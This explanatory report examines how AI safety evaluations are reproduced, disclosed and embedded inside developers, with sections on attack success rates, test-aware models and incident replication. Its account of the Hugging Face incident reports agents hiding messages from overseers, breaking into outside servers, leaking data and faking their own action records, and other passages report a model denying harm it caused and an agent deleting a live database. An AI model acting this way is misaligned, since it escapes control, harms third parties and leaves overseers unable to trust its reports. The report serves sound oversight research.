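Raw outputs can sometimes replace those extra tasks. If both teams used the same 100 tasks, they could compare results task by task. Suppose Heron repeated all 12 of its earlier successes in Brightwater's test and completed 9 more tasks. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of those 9 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the chance of all 9 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%. That is strong evidence of a real difference. If Heron had instead gained 14 tasks and lost 5, the totals would be the same,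 but luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires Larkfield's result for each task, not just its total of 12.

If Larkfield has to decide before anyone can run more tasks, it should give more weight to Brightwater's 21, because weak elicitation lowers scores. This holds only if Brightwater has read the outputs and ruled out cheating.

### Why careful teams get different results

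A real gap may come from unequal elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes tests in which UK AISI gave models simulated networks to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI also found, on its own simulated networks, that GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work to keep important details in context. Larkfield and Brightwater could therefore both be right about Heron if Brightwater let it work for longer.

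Teams may also count successes differently. Researchers often describe safeguards by their attack success rate, the share of attempts to get past them that work. Suppose each attempt on Heron's filter has a 5% chance of success. A team that counts every attempt separately will report about 5%. A team that tries each request 10 times, and counts the request as a success if any attempt works, will report

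1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

for the same filter. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Alexandra Chouldechova and others, who found that such choices often explain the differences between published rates better than the quality of the attacks does.

Capability tests have the same problem. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Many count only the first attempt, but one from Anthropic counts any success in 8 attempts and one from OpenAI counts any success in 16.

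Teams also have to decide how to count successes that come from cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. For the earlier GPT-5.4, disallowing these successes cut METR's estimate of the model's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI's playbook. The most extreme case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026).

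Two teams may test different models under the same name. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI later explained why people disagreed about how the two companies' models compared. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which was very close to the standard GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests, which were too easy to show a difference between them.

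### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two dangers. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, may be released without the safeguards it needs, and a model that behaves well only during tests may be given more freedom than it should have.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform by making it clear to the model that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered nearly everything correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in versions without the threat. The correct answers alone therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 answered honestly because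 it was honest or because it had worked out what the testers were looking for.

Reproducing a result does not solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. If Heron recognises Larkfield's tasks as a test, it will probably recognise them again when Brightwater runs them, and the two teams will agree on a misleading score. An exact rerun can even make recognition easier, because it reuses published tasks that may have ended up in a model's training data.

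Brightwater would have a better chance with a different method, such as hiding its tasks among ordinary work copied from real users or checking whether Heron's score changes when the tasks look less like a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Even then, finding no signs of recognition would not prove that there was none.

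### Few developers publish enough for a rerun

Most outsiders cannot try to reproduce a safety result because they do not have the materials. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and the average score was about 40 out of 100. The companies published many test results but very little that would let anyone check them.

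| Subject of the tests | Companies that published results | Companies that published the code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | 3 of 13 | None |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorized the answer.

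The average fell by about a third from 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter in 2025 and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged. The 2025 scores also describe models from the first half of that year, which companies have since replaced several times. The index measures only public disclosure, so a company gets no credit for showing its prompts privately to a trusted evaluator.

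IBM's overall score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But those disclosures were about Granite 3.3, which was not a frontier model. IBM put the total cost of a model in the same family at $10 million. Granite 3.3's risk tests are probably less dangerous to publish than those for a model like Astra, and IBM's rivals have less to learn from them.

### What outsiders could check about Mythos

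Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders a strong reason to check its claims. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model was a step up. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. They still object that Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on its own methods for measuring capability, so outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

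In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to determine from public evidence whether Anthropic had exaggerated when it claimed a leap in two abilities, finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). The evidence for the two abilities was very different.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined the cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement, though the wide interval leaves much doubt about its size.

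The index could only be as good as the results others had published. On ExploitBench, Epoch AI could download the full records for other models, but for the April version of Mythos Preview it had only the average score on each problem. The security company XBOW had tested the model on a private benchmark, and Epoch AI could not confirm any details beyond a published chart. Epoch AI had to rely on these results without being able to check them fully, though that does not mean they were wrong.

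The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations searching for flaws. With that much more searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

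One small case supports this explanation. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had reportedly already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Someone could settle the question by giving an older model the same code, harness and budget as Mythos Preview and comparing what the two found. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that was still hard enough for this comparison.

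### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

Wang, Alam and colleagues tried to reproduce real incidents in which AI agents had caused harm (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, November 2026). Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to search for public reports and rebuild each incident offline with invented data. It also builds a matched control, a copy of the situation that lacks only the supposed cause.

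In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the public account, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the customer's website. Wang and colleagues recreated this setup, along with a control in which the development work used a temporary database. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that sharing the database was the cause.

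Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek were tested on 108 replications developed from a set of 253 incidents. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, compared with 0% to 1% of control sessions. An ordinary computer program determined whether harm had occurred by checking the files and records afterwards. The agents' own accounts would have been unreliable evidence, because one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

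Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. This does not mean that current models usually cause it, because a replication counted if any model caused the harm even once. At first, the five models did not cause it in 51 of the 108 replications. The researchers then tried older or weaker models and corrected some of the rebuilt situations, for instance by adding a missing product detail, until they had reproduced the harm in 39 of the 51.

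The project also compared rerunning a replication with rebuilding it from scratch. When the researchers ran 15 of their replications 30 more times each with one model, every replication that had produced harm did so again, and the others never did. They also had a second AI model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was almost the same (11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. With about three sessions per incident, chance may explain some of the disagreement, but two teams could still report nearly the same average and disagree about which situations are dangerous.

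Twelve replications never worked, mostly because the original reports left out what led up to the harmful step. Companies and journalists rarely give the model's version, its instructions or the software around it. Brightwater needs some of the same details from Larkfield. The catalogue also includes only reported incidents, and the rates come from simulations, so the rates do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

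### Better reports and shared tools

Rerunning the ROGUE-AI replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so price is not always the obstacle. Developers could make their own tests easier to check by writing better reports. In its playbook, OpenAI wants outside evaluators to state what claim they are testing and describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget and the elicitation methods. It also wants them to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and sandbagging.

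OpenAI's list covers most of what Brightwater needs, but not the threshold or its rationale. A report could include everything on the list and still leave readers unable to judge a claim of "no serious uplift". OpenAI also allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality.

STREAM, a 2025 standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, sets out how developers should report evaluations in documents such as system cards, beginning with chemistry and biology. A good report would let an expert spot a weak test without seeing its questions, but Brightwater would still need them to rerun the test.

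Shared software removes some accidental differences between teams. Inspect, a free testing framework from UK AISI, lets different organisations run a test with the same code. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect and added new tasks, it retested models so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own software for coding agents. The baseline protects against a very weak harness, but testers who all rely on one developer's software may miss the same problems. Publishing the code is not enough either. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of security research, warns that published materials may be incomplete or may not run.

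Cryptography could help show which model answered. Larkfield could publish a fingerprint of Heron's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one of them. It could then attach a mathematical proof to each answer, showing that it came from weights with that fingerprint without revealing them. Brightwater would know that it was testing the same checkpoint as Larkfield, and customers could check that they were getting it too. Producing such proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers, which makes them hard to use with very large models. A signed statement from a secure chip takes less computing, but people then have to trust the chip and its maker. Neither method would show that Larkfield had used good prompts or a large enough budget.

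### Dangerous questions and spoiled tests

Developers have a serious objection to publishing everything. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may help someone make one, particularly if it includes the correct answers. Publication can also spoil a test for later models, which is one reason evaluators keep questions private too, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

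The objection is strong for the prompts, the raw outputs and the scoring rules, which often contain the answers, but much weaker for the rest. Larkfield could usually name the checkpoint, state the budget, describe the tools in general terms and explain why it chose a threshold of 15, all without helping an attacker or giving away a question.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for dangerous materials. The tiers limit what a developer may conclude from evidence it keeps secret.

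| Tier | Who sees the materials | What Larkfield could claim about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The full claim, with ordinary scientific support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | The full claim, with the reviewers' published reservations |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | That it ran a test, but not that Heron is below the threshold or safe to release |

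Developers would also have to state which version they tested, under what conditions, and what remained uncertain. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a panel accepts a claim but notes that the automatic grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample. In a case like Heron's, errors at that rate could account for most of the gap between 12 and 21 if they all went in the same direction.

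Other fields already use confidential review. Medical ethics boards review private patient records, and security teams often examine new software flaws before the public hears of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time, and they propose starting with no more than five papers a year. The panel would also face the usual shortage of qualified people without ties to the companies. The proposed rules would apply only to papers at a scientific conference, while developers make most of their claims about release in system cards. A developer that disliked the rules could avoid them by not submitting a paper.

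Testers can keep a test useful for longer by keeping some of its questions secret. Brightwater could write 200 tasks to the same specification, publish 100 and keep the rest secret. If a later version of Heron completed 40 of the public tasks but only 20 of the secret ones, it would probably have learned from the public set. Brightwater could then publish the secret tasks that were safe to share and write new ones to replace them. Readers would have to trust Brightwater's score on the secret tasks for a while, but they could check its earlier work.

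## Evaluators who work inside the companies

Even a highly reproducible test examines only the model the testers received, at the time they received it. By then Larkfield's engineers may have spent two months using Heron to write code and run experiments on the company's network. If Heron did damage in those months, Brightwater's test in the week before launch would come too late to prevent it. Several evaluators therefore want to work inside the companies, with access close to that of the staff. METR worked briefly inside Anthropic in March 2026 and inside OpenAI that summer, and in the autumn both companies announced longer arrangements.

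### What a test at release misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is not enough. One reason is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, for instance if the model interferes with the training of its successor. Another is that testers cannot learn from a checkpoint what procedures a company follows, such as how its staff respond to an alarm outside working hours.

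Models that recognise tests add to the problem. Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

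Companies also build models they never intend to sell. A release gate does not apply to these models, however dangerous they are, because they are never released.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could attack software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models being tested had weaker safeguards than the ones customers use, because the company wanted to find out what they could do.

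The trouble had started during training in May. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and, in many cases, offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been using a message board, and the tests resumed.

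By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the company linked this to Hugging Face the next day.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass.

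Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing. Release-testing the models OpenAI did plan to sell would not have helped much either. Agents running one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the break-in and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. In an entry dated 9 July, two days before the break-in, Apollo Research had reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That finding may well be correct, but Apollo was comparing Sol with other models, while the Sol agents at OpenAI had reduced safeguards and could read messages from hundreds of other agents.

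### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and later to give them a more complete set, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access.

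METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. It reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

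METR also found that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for details of how the test was scored, and less for answers to steal, contrary to the usual explanation. They had also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained successful fakes, all of them small. Developers rely on these transcripts to find out what an agent did, so even a small amount of faking is a problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe.

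The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period the questions covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's response to the incident was also out of scope. The outsiders therefore did not examine why OpenAI had failed to act on the warning signs, which is probably the most important question for anyone deciding how far to trust its procedures. They could not query the model most responsible, and they had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

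OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. It also admitted that, while drafting and negotiating the report, it worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

Finding out why a model behaves like this requires even deeper access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and count them, and ideally to retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

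### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had studied the risk from internal agents a few months before the incident, in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

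METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval to publish. Some earlier agreements had required a company's approval, so this arrangement gave METR more independence.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

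The events of July fit that forecast fairly well. The Hugging Face agents were not fully rogue, because OpenAI had started them itself, but hundreds of them worked together for days on something nobody had authorised. The pilot's warning did not stop them, since it described a general danger rather than a specific fault that a company could fix.

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. The report names four participants, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

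METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These choices probably did little to weaken the overall conclusion, which was not reassuring. But they make the report much less useful for judging any one company, because a reader cannot tell whether all four had similar weaknesses or one was far worse.

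### The pledges of September and the contracts that followed

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The idea spread quickly after the Hugging Face incident. Dario Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The AI Evaluator Forum links to supportive posts by three more chief executives: Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

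On 15 October, Anthropic went further than a supportive post, which commits a company to very little, and announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Amodei had promised that the arrangement would continue. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that tries to explain models by examining their internal workings.

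The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the most detailed. The table compares them with METR's two earlier projects.

| Assessor | Scope | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Best internal models with raw reasoning; facts about their use and monitoring | One month assessed | Joint report that no company could veto; each could withhold its own non-public information |
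| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Six days on site | One report, after redactions by OpenAI |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential facts, but not just because they are unfavourable |
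| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only, after any redactions |

METR's new work at OpenAI starts with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will see checkpoints, samples of the model's work, and monitoring records. Such evidence might have exposed Internal Model 1 in May or June.

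Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent check in the way that METR's might be.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has promised not to publish results about such models. If METR had accepted this restriction in August, it could not have published what it found about Internal Model 1. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's management, will get Transluce's full report, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on any findings about internal models.

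### Starting from the developer's claims

Evaluators who work inside a company need access, and they also need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer first state its safety claims, and that the evaluators then try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. This puts the burden of making a case on the developer, and any claim it avoids making leaves an obvious gap.

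Apollo Research applies embedded evaluation to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to defeat the measures that align or control it or its successors.

| Larkfield's claim about Heron | Evidence that Brightwater might check |
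|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The training tasks, how Larkfield scored them, and samples of Heron's attempts |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Larkfield's tests, and Brightwater's own attempts to provoke it |
| Heron never attempted subversion while Larkfield was using it | Records of internal use, and every alert from the monitoring |
| Larkfield would notice if Heron reasoned about subversion | Whether monitors catch examples that Brightwater has planted |

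Claims like the third are much easier to disprove than to verify, because a single clear case of subversion would refute them. But suppose Larkfield has records of a million sessions with Heron, and Brightwater reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds nothing. As with clean attempts on a safeguard, the full million could still include about 1,000 cases of subversion. Brightwater could use AI to search all million, but it would need to know how often the search missed a case. If Heron had learned to fake its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale, even reading every session might not be enough.

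The first claim requires the most access, because nobody can check it by testing the finished model. In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training in depth, including the checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo wants this to become a standard part of frontier AI safety and intends to offer such assessments itself, so it stands to gain from the proposal. The Hugging Face incident is still good evidence for the proposal, since OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1.

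OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September, with four areas to examine and seven principles. One principle is that the company should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that one of the company's public claims is false. Delaying such a finding protects nobody, and customers go on relying on the claim.

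### Supervisors in banks and inspectors in nuclear plants

Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is helpful partly because it shows that some of OpenAI's restrictions are ordinary. Charnock and colleagues describe the European Central Bank's on-site inspections, where inspectors work to a scope and timetable set in advance. They get a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In the United States, some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

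Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, accept tighter limits. They can visit only agreed points within declared sites, and the country may send its own people along. The agency also needs the country's consent for each inspector, partly to protect the country's industrial secrets. OpenAI's demand to approve Transluce's staff is therefore not unusual in itself.

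The large difference is that the European Central Bank has the legal power to decide what its inspectors examine, whereas OpenAI decides whether to grant a request from Transluce. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or take a concern to the committee directly. The committee can delay a release, which makes it a reasonable place to appeal to, but it is part of the organisation Transluce is assessing.

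A supervisor in a bank also stays long enough to notice changes. Larkfield might change its monitoring software every few weeks, so evaluators who visited for six weeks in December would learn little about its state in June. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and developers to give reasons whenever they refuse a request for information.

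### Less access than an employee has

By that standard, OpenAI's first phase is modest. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

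NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

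The objection about Slack is strong. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders responding to the outage in July did not know about them. Information that stays in one part of a company is unlikely to appear in a formal document, though it may well appear in a chat between engineers. An evaluator might also have missed it, but would have had a chance of finding it.

Apollo also faces limits on using what staff tell it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer mentions over lunch that the company switched off part of Heron's monitoring for a week. Under terms like Apollo's, Brightwater could publish this only if Larkfield formally confirmed it or Brightwater found independent proof. If Larkfield refused to confirm it, Brightwater could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. These terms protect the company from rumours, and the right to report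 a refusal gives it some reason to answer. But the engineer may speak less freely if the company has to be told.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Access to raw reasoning, training data and unreleased checkpoints is far more than outsiders usually get, but much less than a senior researcher at OpenAI has.

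Whether that is enough depends on the claim being examined. Transluce can probably judge the quality of selected alignment tests without reading anyone's messages. Apollo has a harder task because it must decide whether models have attempted subversion anywhere inside the company. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

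### Starting before anyone has to

OpenAI could end the programme without breaking a promise to any of its assessors. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and OpenAI could choose not to renew them. OpenAI and Transluce intend Transluce to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. METR acknowledged in both of its reports that an evaluator hoping to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

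Voluntary schemes can also put the companies that join at a disadvantage. If Larkfield invites Brightwater in and a competitor does not, only Larkfield's failures will appear in the newspapers. The findings could also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that such risks could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to give evaluators shallower access.

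There is still a good case for starting now, because nobody has much experience of embedding evaluators in an AI company, and anyone writing a law today would have to guess what access they need. The Hugging Face investigators found gaps in their data only after they had begun, and OpenAI filled some of them. An evaluator who already has a contract, a laptop and some knowledge of the company's systems can also begin work soon after an incident. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators arrived ten days after OpenAI's security alert and needed two more visits to get the fuller records.

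Developers benefit too. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and an evaluator who found a similar weakness in advance could save a company much more than the cost of desks and staff time. The arrangement may be harder on evaluation organizations, because they have few qualified people, and someone who spends four months at OpenAI cannot spend that time testing another company's model.

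The first contracts will also provide some evidence of how open OpenAI is willing to be. Transluce plans to publish what extra access it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will be able to see whether OpenAI refused requests that a senior member of its own alignment team would expect it to grant.

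## What is published and whether developers act on it

The public learns only what an embedded evaluator can publish, however much the evaluator learns inside the company. The developer usually reads the report before publication and can often remove parts of it. The developer also decides whether to act on the published findings.

### From draft to publication

Suppose Brightwater drafts a report on Heron with three findings. Heron completed 21 of 100 planning tasks, above Larkfield's threshold of 15. Eight of the 100 new wordings Brightwater tried got past the biology filter. Larkfield had switched off part of Heron's monitoring for a week.

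Brightwater sends the draft to Larkfield, whose staff may find a real mistake, such as a test run on an old version of the filter. They may also ask Brightwater to remove the 8 wordings, which a criminal could copy, or argue that 21 is too high because Brightwater graded the plans leniently. Brightwater then decides whether to change its text, print Larkfield's objection beside it, or leave the text unchanged.

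How much Larkfield can hide depends on the rights it has under the contract.

| Larkfield's right | What it could do | What readers could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| To approve the report | Block it, or hold back approval until Brightwater softens it | Possibly nothing, not even that Brightwater did the work |
| To redact the report | Remove the 8 wordings, the score of 21 or the week without monitoring, if the contract covers them | The conclusions, and that evidence is missing if Brightwater may say so |
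| To see the report early | Point out errors, prepare a reply, repair the filter | Everything Brightwater chose to write |

A right to approve the report can suppress a finding even if Larkfield never uses it, because Brightwater may leave out the monitoring lapse to avoid having the whole report blocked. A right to redact is milder if it covers only a few kinds of information. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact anything non-public could let Larkfield remove almost all the evidence. A right to see the report early hides nothing permanently, but Larkfield could use the time to publish a more flattering account first, or keep asking for another week, so the contract should fix a publication date.

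Developers can also withhold information without changing the evaluator's text. METR's pilot with four companies, for example, let a company leave without METR revealing it. A developer can also keep evidence out of its own report. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, so a reader could easily have thought that nothing was missing. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest of the evidence was appropriate.

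Some redactions matter very little. According to METR staff member Lucas Sato, METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was published without details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a public document not intended as formal oversight. The latter argument is weaker now that developers present such work as a way of holding them to account.

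Anthropic set narrower terms for the METR team it began hosting in October 2026. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. The AI Evaluator Forum would also put a time limit on redactions.

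### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR published the first big report after that announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November under a much broader right. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything might stop the pace from rising further. The answers bear on release decisions because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each one.

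Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the work began.

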